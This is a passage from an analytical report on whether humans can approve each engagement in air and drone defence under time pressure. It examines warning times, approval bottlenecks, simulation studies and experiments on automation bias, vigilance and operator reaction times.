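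Sensors can also listen instead of transmitting. *Team 6 Acoustic Lily Pads Final Report* (2024) examined whether a passive network could help defend Guam against cruise missiles and one-way attack drones flying below 100 metres. How much warning acoustic sensors give again depends on their placement. Sound takes about nine seconds to travel 3 km, while a drone at 30 metres per second moves only about 260 metres in that time. A missile at 300 metres per second would arrive about a second after its sound. A microphone on the base would give useful warning of the drone but almost none of the missile. A microphone 50 km out could give useful warning of both by radioing ahead.

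For slow drones, the difference between 85 seconds and one second in the table comes entirely from how far away the defender first detected them. If an operator has one second because a drone was first detected at 500 metres, automatic fire is one remedy and a sensor placed 2 km further out is another. Anyone who cites that one second as a reason for automatic fire has to explain why the sensor would not work.

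Hills, trees and buildings can hide a low drone however good the radar is. *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), a National Academies report, found that cruise missiles flying over land are hard to pick out from ground echoes and that mission planners can route them behind terrain. More sensors help, but the farther out the ring of sensors is, the more it needs. If each sensor covers 2 km of the ring, a circle 3 km from the base needs about ten and a circle 10 km out needs more than 30. Somebody has to power, connect and guard all of them, possibly on land the base does not own.

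The attacker can also launch from inside the ring, where a longer detection range adds no time. A drone released from a truck 1 km away leaves at most about 18 seconds, even if the defender detects it at takeoff. Ousborne raised the same problem for ships near a hostile shore, where mobile launchers can fire and drive away. A subsonic missile launched from 10 km away would leave about 19 seconds, and a supersonic one less than two.

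Detecting an object sooner does not necessarily mean identifying it sooner. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, simulated the defence of a coastal site against small drones. Their system needed radar and radio detections to agree, then a camera to confirm the object and a human supervisor to authorise a response. The camera covered less area than the other sensors, which limited how early the system could confirm a threat. The researchers treated this as partly a problem of sensor placement. If a commander requires visual confirmation, D in the formula should be the camera's range, not the radar's. Longer detection ranges also pick up more birds, civilian aircraft and friendly drones, which a person or machine has to distinguish from threats. Increasing the radius from 3 km to 10 km multiplies the area under watch by about 11.

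A defender can usually gain meaningful time against a slow drone. Against a grenade, physics fixes the time available. The same is very nearly true of a fast missile flying low over the sea, unless the defender can keep a radar in the air or a sensor far forward.

### The 90-second missile

Michael's missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound, or more than about 1,700 metres per second near sea level. The warning time depends largely on the missile's height.

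If it flew at 5 metres, the ship in the table would see it at 27.6 km, 16 seconds before impact, with about eight seconds left for a decision. A US Navy research notice, reproduced by the contract-tracking site HigherGov, gives a similar figure of as little as 10 seconds above the horizon for low-flying hypersonic missiles, compared with several minutes to respond to one on a ballistic path. 90 seconds is therefore far too generous for a low-flying missile.

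A missile at high altitude comes over the horizon much earlier. DIACC's *Hypersonic Aircraft*, an article from an air chiefs' conference in Dubai, calculates that a radar could have a line of sight to Russia's 3M22 missile from 582 km away if the missile flew at 20,000 metres. At the speed the article assumes, the missile would pass overhead three minutes and 32 seconds later. That is again an upper limit, since the echo may be too weak to detect even when the radar has a clear view.

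The National Research Council considered a hypothetical radar that could detect a target with a radar cross section of one square metre at about 300 km. A missile travelling at eight times the speed of sound would cover that distance in about two minutes. If its cross section were a hundredth of a square metre, the radar would detect it at about 94 km, leaving less than 40 seconds. The committee concluded that a small radar cross section protected a hypersonic missile more than extra speed did. Michael's 90 seconds is therefore plausible for a missile at high altitude, though it does not follow from the missile's speed or altitude.

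It also leaves a person more time to decide than he suggested. At 1,700 metres per second, 90 seconds of flight means detection at 153 km. Suppose the defender needs five seconds to form a track and wants to hit the missile 20 km away, with an interceptor averaging 1,500 metres per second. The missile's last 20 km takes 12 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 13, so about 60 seconds remain for the decision. That is nearly three times what the supersonic missile in the table leaves, and more than Gloucester's crew needed from first echo to launch. If Michael meant that all 90 seconds were available for deciding, the person has another 30 seconds.

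A minute could still be too short for an officer who had to reach a headquarters and wait for a reply. Michael's version for Pirate Wires also involved a barrage of missiles, while the formula covers only one. But for a single missile, 90 seconds does not by itself show that a person cannot make the decision.

Satellites could lengthen the warning because the horizon does not hide the missile from above. Vice Admiral Jon Hill of the US Missile Defense Agency said a new satellite sensor would track hypersonic missiles in flight and ships would handle the final defence, Seapower reports. A missile from China to the continental United States has to travel roughly 10,000 km, which would take more than an hour and a half at 1,700 metres per second and about 25 minutes even at four times that speed. If satellites tracked it throughout, the first warning would come long before the last 90 seconds,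 and officers could use the time between to decide whether to fire when it arrived.

Consulting a crew on the ground would add little delay for Golden Dome's orbital weapons. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up to a geostationary satellite, 36,000 km above the equator, and back down. Sending the crew the data and returning their order would take about half a second of the 90 seconds, plus whatever delay the network's equipment added.

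Michael's case is stronger if the satellite has to hit the missile soon after launch. The interceptor then has to arrive before the rocket's engine burns out and the target becomes harder to see, and it may have a long way to go. If it started 300 km from the meeting point and flew at 5 km per second, the flight would take 60 of the 90 seconds. Establishing a track would take another five, leaving 25 for the decision.

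## Simulations: what happens when many targets arrive together

An operator has about 85 seconds to decide about a small drone detected 3 km away. If twenty such drones arrive together, the operator has the same 85 seconds for all twenty. The problem here is the number of targets rather than their speed, and a simple model shows most of its consequences.

### A ceiling on approvals

Suppose that all the targets appear at once and leave T seconds for decisions, that k operators share the work, and that each approval takes h seconds. The most they can approve is:

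approvals ≤ kT/h

If T is 85 seconds and h is ten seconds, one operator can clear eight drones and two can clear 16, or 17 if they can split the last one between them. The ten seconds is an assumption. Checking a clear camera picture might take two seconds, and an ambiguous radar contact a minute.

The defender can raise this limit by adding operators, shortening each approval or detecting the drones sooner. An extra kilometre of detection distance gives each operator another 33 seconds, enough for about three more approvals. But the attacker can also add drones. To make the hundred separate decisions General Murray asked about, a base would need 13 operators at their screens when the attack began, and a way to prevent any two of them from checking the same drone.

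How close together the drones arrive matters more than how many there are. If the same hundred arrive evenly over ten minutes, one comes every six seconds. Two operators together clear one every five seconds, so they keep up. A single operator falls behind and clears about 68 before time runs out on the last drone. Twenty drones in one minute could therefore saturate a small crew that several hundred spread over a night might never saturate.

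### Approving a group, or only watching

An operator can get round the ceiling by approving a whole group of targets at once. They look at a screen showing 40 tracks, decide that this is an attack and authorise fire on all of them. The decision takes about as long for 400 tracks as for 40.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the same saving for an operator commanding a swarm of their own robots. The operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if each needs its own command, but more slowly if one command goes to many. Commanding friendly robots is easier, though, because the operator already knows what they are. An operator who gives a single order to shoot 50 unknown objects is assuming that whatever is true of most of them is true of all. If each object has an independent one per cent chance of being friendly or civilian, there is about a 40 per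 cent chance that a group of 50 includes at least one such object.

A crew could approve similar targets as a group. It might authorise fire on the 40 drones that took off from the same field and are flying the same course, then spend ten seconds on each of the few that don't fit. This works only if the objects in each group really are alike, and an attacker who knows the method can send drones along the routes that friendly aircraft use. If the approval also covers objects that have yet to appear, it becomes a standing authorisation that the crew has drawn up hurriedly during the attack.

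The other way to get past this limit is supervised automatic fire, in which the system fires without waiting for approval but an operator can veto a target. This doesn't let the operator check targets any faster, because someone who needs ten seconds to decide whether to approve a target also needs about ten seconds to decide whether to veto it. Against 40 drones, one operator can examine eight, and the system fires at the other 32 unchecked.

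The table compares the arrangements in two invented attacks. In both, all the drones are hostile and arrive together, every interceptor hits, and operators have 85 seconds and need ten for each target.

| Arrangement | Drones stopped: 20 drones, 12 interceptors | Drones stopped: 40 drones, 40 interceptors | Targets in the larger attack that the system fires on without an individual check |
|---|---|---|---|
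| Approval per target, one operator | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Approval per target, two operators | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| One approval for the whole group | 12 | 40 | 40 |
| Automatic fire, one operator with a veto | 12 | 40 | 32 |

In the smaller attack, adding a second operator helps as much as automatic fire because the interceptors run out first. In the larger one, the defender would need five operators to match automatic fire.

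If a system needs human approval to fire, the targets that nobody has time to check fly on. If it fires unless a person vetoes, it shoots them. Shooting them may be the better default over a front line where nearly everything in the air is hostile, but it would not be near a working airport.

So an advocate who cites saturation as a reason to drop human approval of each target can't then offer a person watching each target as the safeguard. A supervisor could still have a veto that stops all firing, because it takes only one judgement to notice that the system is firing in the wrong direction or when no attack is under way. That veto would probably not save one friendly helicopter among 40 drones, and using it would halt the defence against all the drones.

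### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have studied a closely related problem for more than 20 years, though they usually ask how many of their own robots a person can run. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed an estimate that they called "fan-out". It depends on how long a robot can work acceptably while its operator ignores it (NT, for neglect time) and how long the operator needs to deal with it (IT, for interaction time):

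fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT

A robot that can work alone for 50 seconds and then needs ten seconds of attention gives a fan-out of six. The same calculation gives the ceiling on approvals. A drone that an operator must approve as a target within 85 seconds can wait for 75 and then needs ten seconds of attention, so its fan-out is 8.5. Unlike the robot, the drone needs the operator's attention only once.

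Olsen and Goodrich also described how to measure fan-out directly, by giving people more and more robots until adding another no longer improves the result. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood later found performance levelled off at about eight robots in a simulated search, but the paper also found tasks where it did not level off. Other experiments have produced figures from one to 12 robots or aircraft. These figures apply to particular tasks and software, so none is a general limit on human attention.

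The time each interaction takes also varies. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divided it into four parts: choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what to do, and giving the command. Choosing takes longer as the number of robots grows, and they expected the same of recall when the robots' situations differ. Giving the command was a minor part, which suggests that a faster button would save a defence crew very little time. Software that shows the operator the most urgent target, with the evidence already laid out, could save more.

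Researchers still use the formula to size drone fleets. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a system for supervising inspection drones, used pilot sessions to measure how long each kind of interaction took. Taking manual control after a collision warning or a lost satellite signal took about 38 seconds, including five for the pilot to grasp the situation, and replanning a route took about 51 seconds. These tasks differ from approving a shot, but their times suggest that ten seconds is quick for any task that requires thought.

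The original estimate assumes that the operator turns to each robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting (WT):

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If the robot in the earlier example also waits 15 seconds before anyone attends to it, its fan-out drops from six to three. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

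To measure both kinds of waiting, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, to supervise four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Each used one of four versions of the software. The simplest gave them a table of times, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

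Operators' failure to notice problems caused an average delay of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. In the busier session, accounting for waiting time reduced the estimated number of drones one person could manage by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest when the operator had only a veto, but operators using that version still missed things that needed their attention.

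Contrary to the researchers' expectations, a version of the software that warned of busy periods and recommended schedule changes did badly, because people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warned against applying the numbers elsewhere. Their participants were also managing an attack rather than identifying incoming objects. Still, the experiment gives a good reason to treat kT/h as optimistic, because it leaves out the time lost when operators wait, overlook a target or have to find their place again.

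### Three simulated defences

Recent simulations model attackers, sensors and weapons together. Borghoff and colleagues simulated their coastal site with a "digital twin", a computer model that runs the real autopilot software. A script played the supervisor who authorises each response, with its decision time set to zero. Over 20 runs, the system took an average of 12.2 seconds from first detection to sending out an interceptor.

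The system spent nearly all of that time waiting for the intruder to fly into range of the next sensor. The computing took almost no time, so a faster processor would not have helped. The figure also depends on when the clock starts. When the researchers switched off the microphones, which detected the drone first but played no part in confirming it, the measured time fell to 5.4 seconds, although the rest of the process was no faster.

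They then delayed the supervisor's decision. The system sent an interceptor in every run when the delay was zero, five or ten seconds after it first confirmed the threat, but in none when the delay was 20 seconds. This was because the software let each confirmation expire after ten seconds, and the camera could renew it only while the drone was in view, so the supervisor had about 18.5 seconds in all. A longer expiry time would give a person longer to think, but would risk sending the interceptor after a drone that had moved.

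This deadline depends on how long the evidence stays fresh, not on when the drone arrives, as in the time formula. It could also be much tighter in a mass attack. If twenty drones entered and left the camera's view together, T in the ceiling on approvals would be 18.5 seconds, and an operator who needed ten seconds per approval could give only one. However, Borghoff and colleagues simulated only one intruder, and they measured whether the system sent an interceptor, not how many attackers got through.

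The same study offers some evidence for keeping a person in the decision. When the researchers fed the system forged radar, radio and camera observations of a drone that did not exist, it declared a confirmed threat and sent an interceptor in all ten runs in which the supervisor authorised a response. Its confidence was just as high in the ten runs where the supervisor refused, but it sent nothing. The refusals were scripted, so they show only that a refusal stops the launch, not that a real officer would have spotted the forgery. An attacker who could forge evidence this well could make a fully automatic defence waste its interceptors before the real attack.

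*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulated an attack with far more targets, sending 50 explosive drones against three protected zones defended by four weapons. The weapons needed time to turn towards each target and half a second to recharge after a shot. Palmas compared a hand-written rule for choosing targets with a program that had learned by trial and error over 80 million simulated steps. Over 500 attacks, the drones did 52.1 per cent of their potential damage against the rule and 40.7 per cent against the learned program.

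Palmas wants people to stay involved in the decision and describes the program as a tool that gives operators a ranked list to approve or change. But the simulation includes no human delay, and the drones' starting distance and speed leave little time for one. They start about 100 metres from the nearest protected ground and fly at 10 to 30 metres per second, so the fastest could arrive in a few seconds and the slowest in perhaps 20. Nobody could approve 50 targets one by one in that time, so an operator would have to approve the program's general approach beforehand or the group as a whole.

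Removing the person would not fully protect the zones either. Both methods were fully automatic in the simulation, and the better one still let through two-fifths of the damage. Better choices reduced the damage by about a fifth, but the defence still had only four weapons with a limited rate of fire. For this defender, detecting the drones earlier or buying a fifth weapon might help more than any change in who makes the decision.

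*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) simulated ten attacking drones and six defending ones. Software assigned defenders to chase attackers and updated the assignments during the attack. The defenders could fly at least three times as fast as the attackers. With perfect sensing, they stopped 99.9 per cent of the attackers over 5,000 runs. When the sensors could miss drones and misjudge their positions, the figure fell to 85.6 per cent.

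No person slowed down either version, so the loss came entirely from poorer information. The loss is more serious than it sounds when a single drone could destroy what is being defended. If each of ten attackers has an independent 85.6 per cent chance of being stopped, the defence stops all ten only about one time in five. Pandey and Muniraj found a similar rate in a separate set of 100 runs with usable sensing, where the defence kept every attacker out in 23 runs.

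In that set, replacing the original method of assigning defenders with a simpler rule that took the best-looking match at each step cut the proportion of clean defences from 23 to 7 per cent. The first interception came about as soon as before, but the simpler rule left an urgent attacker free while defenders chased others. A machine can therefore make poor assignments even when it decides well within the time available.

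The researchers also distinguished three situations. In the first, the defence depends mainly on good decisions. In the second, it detects too few attackers in time for good decisions to compensate. In the third, the defenders are too slow or not agile enough to catch their targets. Removing a human delay could plausibly help in the first situation, but in the other two it would mostly bring the same bad result sooner.

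None of these studies tests the saturation argument directly. To do that, researchers would have to add an approval delay to a simulation with many attackers, then count how many got through as the delay was lengthened step by step. They would also need to vary the number of operators and how many targets they could approve at once. A longer delay should make little difference while interceptors are the bottleneck, but losses should climb once the delay is long enough for approvals to become the bottleneck. Palmas has published the code, so other researchers could try this.

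### What the models leave out

Everything that approaches is hostile in Palmas's simulation, in Pandey and Muniraj's, and in Michael's scenarios. A human check can therefore only add delay, because there are no friendly or civilian aircraft for it to save. Adding an approval step to either simulation without also adding such aircraft would almost inevitably make the defence look worse.

Automated systems also need time to check who owns a drone. *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* (2021) simulated a defence that consults the traffic management system for civilian drones before acting. For a single drone, detection and classification took 1.16 seconds and the check took about 2.5 seconds, excluding the operator's response time. If the defender meant to act at once, the check made up about two-thirds of the total delay. If an automatic system skips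 this check and a human crew does not, part of the system's speed advantage will come from skipping it.

In 20 runs, Borghoff and colleagues made the radio sensor label the contact as civilian traffic, and the system never sent an interceptor. This shows that the software holds fire when a contact is labelled civilian, but not how often a real sensor would get the label right.

Decoys would make saturation worse for both people and machines. If an attacker sends one cheap decoy with every armed drone, a crew needs twice as many approvals, and a machine that fires at everything needs twice as many interceptors. A person who could recognise decoys might save enough interceptors to justify the ten-second delay, but a better sensor might also save them. Palmas lists decoys as future work.

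The models also leave out fatigue. A script does not tire over 20 runs, and even Cummings and Mitchell's volunteers worked for only an hour, after up to two hours of training. Recent mass drone attacks have lasted much longer. The ceiling on approvals also assumes that operators are busy all the time, but Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Keeping one operator at 70 per cent would cut the eight approvals in 85 seconds to five.

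The simulations also make favourable assumptions about the defenders' weapons. Palmas sets no limit on ammunition. Pandey and Muniraj's six defenders could stop all ten attackers only because each defender could chase another attacker after catching one. Many real interceptors destroy themselves along with the target. With six of those, at least four of the ten attackers would get through, however quickly a person or machine decided to fire.

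## Experiments: how people decide under time pressure

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of military aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. Seven seconds is about what a captain would have against a supersonic missile if he wanted time for a second shot. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave a verdict, and the cadets could change their answers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under, had been to university and had taken the same test in 2022.

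### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Participants could tell friend from enemy by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit, then did ten against the clock. In the first five timed rounds, enough of the aircraft was visible for them to work out the answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right or wrong.

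When the AI was wrong in these easier rounds, the cadets abandoned a correct answer to follow it about 8 per cent of the time, and the public about 18 per cent. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The experiment did not test the other form, missing something because the machine did not flag it.

Those percentages understate the effect, because anyone who had already answered wrongly had no correct answer to abandon. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If they were as accurate in the timed rounds, roughly one in nine cadets and one in three members of the public who had the right answer gave it up.

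The public scored 52 per cent on a task with only two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50. This also changes what their result means, because someone who is guessing has good reason to take the advice of a machine that has supposedly been extensively tested. The cadets are a better guide to how people who can do the job treat a machine's mistakes, though they were students taking a 12-minute survey for a few bonus points.

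Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure probably overstates distrust, because it counts everyone who did not switch answers, which seems to include those who had already answered correctly. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The researchers' total is 516, so they can hardly have left out the rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

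The 702 came from a sample of about 9,000 adults who took the test for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). (Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who defended the Phalanx's automatic mode.) Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds where they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI switched about 20 per cent of the time after advice from the AI, those with a middling amount 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. They think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Half the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake.

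Neither experiment isolates the effect of time. The harder rounds varied the time limit but also hid more of the aircraft, and they raised switching by only about three percentage points. Participants also committed to an answer before they heard the advice, whereas an operator may see the computer's label as soon as the track appears. Someone who hasn't already formed an opinion may find it easier to accept a wrong label.

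### Three kinds of reaction time

Officials who call an attack "faster than human reaction time" could mean any of three things.

People take about a quarter of a second to press a button in response to a signal when they already know what the signal will be and what to do about it.

Choosing among several responses takes longer. In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick asked people to press the key that matched whichever of up to ten lamps lit up. The time they needed grew roughly as

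reaction time ≈ 0.15 × log₂(n + 1) seconds

where n is the number of lamps. Doubling the number of lamps therefore added about 0.15 seconds, and choosing among ten took a little over half a second. The lamps were unmistakable, so people only had to find the right key.

Judging an ambiguous track is a different task. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) describes rapid tactical decisions as taking from several seconds to one or two minutes. HMS Gloucester's engagement took under 50 seconds from detection to launch, which is within that range.

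The grenade in the earlier calculation leaves time only to press a button. The supersonic missile leaves 21 seconds, which is more than 80 times as long as a button press takes but may be too short to judge an ambiguous track. Whether a person is fast enough for that missile depends on how much they still have to decide when it appears. ARI wants US law to guarantee at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for time-critical defences. A person can easily press a stop button in that time, but often can't work out whether to press it.

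People can usually decide faster if they accept more mistakes. Suppose each sweep of a radar correctly indicates whether a contact is hostile 70 per cent of the time. An officer who goes with the majority of three sweeps, instead of acting on the first, will be right 78 per cent of the time. That rises to 84 per cent with five sweeps and 90 per cent with nine. If a sweep takes two seconds, going from one sweep to three adds four seconds and improves accuracy by eight percentage points, while going from five to nine adds eight seconds and improves it by only six.

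An automatic system that reads the same radar as a person has to wait for the same sweeps. It can save the time a person spends thinking, but not the time the evidence takes to arrive, which accounted for nearly all the delay in the coastal defence that Borghoff and colleagues simulated. The trade-off between speed and accuracy therefore arises partly from how quickly evidence arrives, and an automatic system that fires after one sweep also makes a hasty decision.

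Waiting for more clues helps only if the clues are independent. If an airliner's transponder is broken, ten unanswered queries provide no more information than one.

### Naval officers in a simulated attack

The US Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its researchers wanted to know how stress affects a ship's officers and what might help them. They built a mock combat information centre, the room from which a warship's crew directs its weapons, with six linked computers that imitated the stations on an Aegis cruiser.

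*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes the first ten team sessions, each with three scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. Aircraft or ships of uncertain origin approached and ignored warnings while civilian and friendly traffic moved around them. The captain and the tactical action officer, supported by four others, had to work out the intruder's intent and respond in time.

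Expert observers noted 148 errors. In 33 cases, the most common error, teams lost the tactical picture, or lost track of what was where and what it was doing. In another 21 cases, someone passed on information within the team and nobody acted on it. Teams were slow to notice or respond to an important contact 15 times. They issued warnings late ten times and too early twice. Hutchins and colleagues report that most of the errors in these baseline tests were omissions, and attribute many of them to the number of tasks the officers had to keep in mind.

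Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that the officers made ordinary memory errors, such as confusing track 7003 with track 7033, recalling a descending aircraft as climbing, and attributing one aircraft's past behaviour to another. Some also formed an early view of a contact and kept it whatever they learned afterwards. A separate study of trained naval air-defence personnel, cited by Hutchins and colleagues, also found that people favoured evidence that fitted their existing opinion.

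Software could prevent many of these errors without taking over the decision to fire. A computer doesn't confuse two track numbers, and it can remind a captain that he has not yet sent a warning. But the list is less useful as evidence that a machine would identify aircraft better. The scenarios ended with the aircraft flying away and had no correct answer, so the observers could judge how a team decided but not whether it was right about the intruder. No team repeated the scenarios without time pressure either, so it is unclear how many of the errors time pressure caused.

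Teams also missed chances to get better evidence. A captain who turns the ship can see whether an approaching aircraft turns to follow it, which is a strong clue to the pilot's intentions. Hutchins and Kowalski found that only one team tried this. An automatic system that only classifies what its sensors report would not get this evidence either, unless it could also order the turn.

Officers could work so fast partly because they relied mostly on recognition. In an analysis that Morrison and colleagues cite, 87 per cent of the exchanges officers used to assess a situation involved matching what they saw to something familiar. In another 12 per cent, they built a story to explain facts that did not fit any pattern. When choosing a response, they nearly always recognised one that the rules of engagement already provided. Michael Riley on HMS Gloucester seems to have worked the same way, since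 he knew the blip was a missile before he could say why.

Recognition is quick because it doesn't involve comparing alternatives, but its reliability depends on experience. An officer who has watched hundreds of jets return to a carrier has learned their usual pattern. When a new kind of drone is in its first week of use, there may be nobody who has learned to recognise it, and a machine trained on recordings of older drones would have the same problem.

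### Mistakes and deference

If people make more mistakes under time pressure, that is a reason to let a machine decide. But they may also defer to the machine more, and then an officer who must approve every shot might catch few of its errors. That would be a reason to doubt that the officer's approval is an effective safeguard, but it wouldn't necessarily mean the machine can be trusted.

One recent medical experiment supports both views. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how people judging pathology images responded to AI suggestions, with and without a countdown. The countdown clearly worsened their judgements when they worked alone, but the decline was less evident when they had AI help. The countdown also moved their answers further towards the AI's. When the AI was wrong, this shift appears to have made their results worse than the time limit alone would explain. Automation bias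 in its purest form occurred in about 7 per cent of cases.

This fits the hypothesis that people short of time rely on automation to cope with the extra work. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues applied it to officers matching missiles to missions. Cummings had found a related problem in software for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. A test of a simple decision aid for that task showed signs of automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

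People in the pathology and West Point experiments deferred to the AI much less than they would have if, as ARI argues, deference and short decision times turned supervision into rubber-stamping. The cadets did not follow the AI every time it contradicted them.

The experiments may understate the danger in another way, though. The adviser in the aircraft test was wrong half the time, and nobody would install a real identification system that bad. People who work with a machine that is nearly always right have little reason to keep checking it. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a system classify 5,000 contacts correctly may fail to notice that it has got the next one wrong.

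Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. The evidence was much weaker in the studies that did find bias among experts doing realistic tasks. An air-defence crew is closer to the experts, and has a much better reason to pay attention than the participants in any of these studies.

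Even an attentive supervisor can add more errors than they correct if the machine is already accurate. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 contacts and gets ten wrong. Its supervisor corrects eight of the errors but also wrongly overrules 5 per cent of the correct classifications, which adds about 50 errors and raises the total from ten to about 52. If the system had got 200 wrong, the same supervisor would have corrected 160 and added 40, cutting the total from 200 to 80. The case for a human check therefore depends on how often the machine is wrong and how often people overrule it when it is right.

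The errors also have different consequences. A supervisor who can only stop shots will never cause a wrong shoot-down by overruling the machine, but each mistaken veto lets a weapon through. In the first example, most of the 50 added errors might be drones that reach a base, which a commander might accept near a busy airport but not at the front.

### Whether a supervisor can step in

Under supervised automatic fire, the person has nothing to do until the machine makes a mistake, and people are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying why radar operators missed targets, had people watch a pointer move in steps round a clock face for two hours. They had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of these jumps.

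A supervisor's attention can also drop because the machine seems to be doing well. Researchers compared three automated aids for a supervisory task and found that all three improved performance and reduced workload, but complacency appeared regardless of the degree of automation. With the most automated aid, people had trouble going back to doing the job by hand. Unnoticed problems also caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

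Vigilance research is more relevant to a single misidentified target than to a drone swarm, which would get most sentries' attention. For example, the system might mark a helicopter as hostile on a screen where every other mark is correct. That error is a rare, faint signal of the kind Mackworth's volunteers missed.

Automated driving provides the most measurements of how long people take to step in. In a typical experiment, a car drives itself in a simulator while the driver watches or does something else, until an alarm signals the driver to take over. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in 2019 and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take control. The averages in different experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. In a test by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers who had no need to hurry took between about two and 26 seconds.

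An air defence supervisor who reacted as quickly as the average driver could press a stop button within the 21 seconds that the supersonic missile leaves, but one who reacted as slowly as the slowest driver would miss that deadline. A close-in weapon may fire within a second or two of identifying its target, which is less time than the average driver needed.

Driving experiments probably make the supervisor's job look too easy, mainly because the car alerts the driver when it detects that it has reached a limit. A defence system that has confidently mistaken an airliner for a missile hasn't detected a problem, so it raises no alarm and the supervisor must find the error unprompted. The driver can also look through the windscreen and see a blocked lane, while a supervisor may have only a symbol and a few numbers. Takeover times usually run only until the driver touches the controls, which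 can be well before the driver understands the situation.

In other ways driving is the harder task. Many of the drivers were reading or playing a game when the alarm sounded, and they had to steer as well as react. A sentry on duty should already be watching, has trained for the task, and may need to press only one button. The driving results are therefore reasonable evidence about how quickly people respond to a clear prompt, but they provide little evidence about whether a supervisor would notice a wrong target without a prompt.

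A supervisor who knows that friendly aircraft are due can also order the whole system to hold fire before they arrive, without having to catch individual mistakes. This requires the airfield to telephone and someone to act on the call. Failing to act on information was the second most common error in the TADMUS tally.

### Training, displays and stated confidence

A crew's performance under pressure can change. The TADMUS researchers tried to improve it with a prototype display that showed officers each track's history of height and distance, marked when each response would be useful, and listed the evidence for and against treating the contact as a threat. An early version also compared the contact with known types. The designers left as much of the decision as they could to the officers.

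Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight expert teams. Each team played two scenarios with its usual equipment alone and two with the new display added, in an order that varied between teams. With the new display, teams picked out significantly more of the contacts that five independent experts had judged most important early and midway through a scenario, but there was no difference by the end. Teams were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against an imminent threat, and they spent less time asking each other for basic facts.

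The display made no difference to how often the teams warned approaching aircraft or locked a targeting radar on to them. Several of the experts thought this might be a good sign, because such actions are provocative and a captain with a clear picture of the situation can hold off. It might also mean that the display did not help with warnings. The experiment had only eight teams, and the researchers could not tell which part of the display had helped.

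The teams recognised important contacts earlier with the same sensors and the same people, which gave them more time to choose a response themselves. A navy that finds its crews too slow could therefore try a better display before it gives up human approval of each target, although no display would help against a weapon that leaves only a fraction of a second to decide.

A display's style affects how easily a person can check the machine. A *command* display tells the officer what to do, such as engage track 7033. A *status* display shows the facts that would justify doing it. Hutchins and colleagues preferred status displays for most purposes, because an officer who receives only an order has to work out the reasons for it before he can tell whether it is right, and under time pressure he might just obey. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET,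 likewise concluded that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

Training probably also helps, though the West Point comparison is weak evidence for it. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, background in AI and practice scores. But the cadets also took the test three years after the public did, all came from one country, and had won places at a selective academy. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. An American military experiment that gave some tactical teams extra training provides better evidence. The training significantly changed how well the teams performed, while the level of stress in the test had no conclusive effect.

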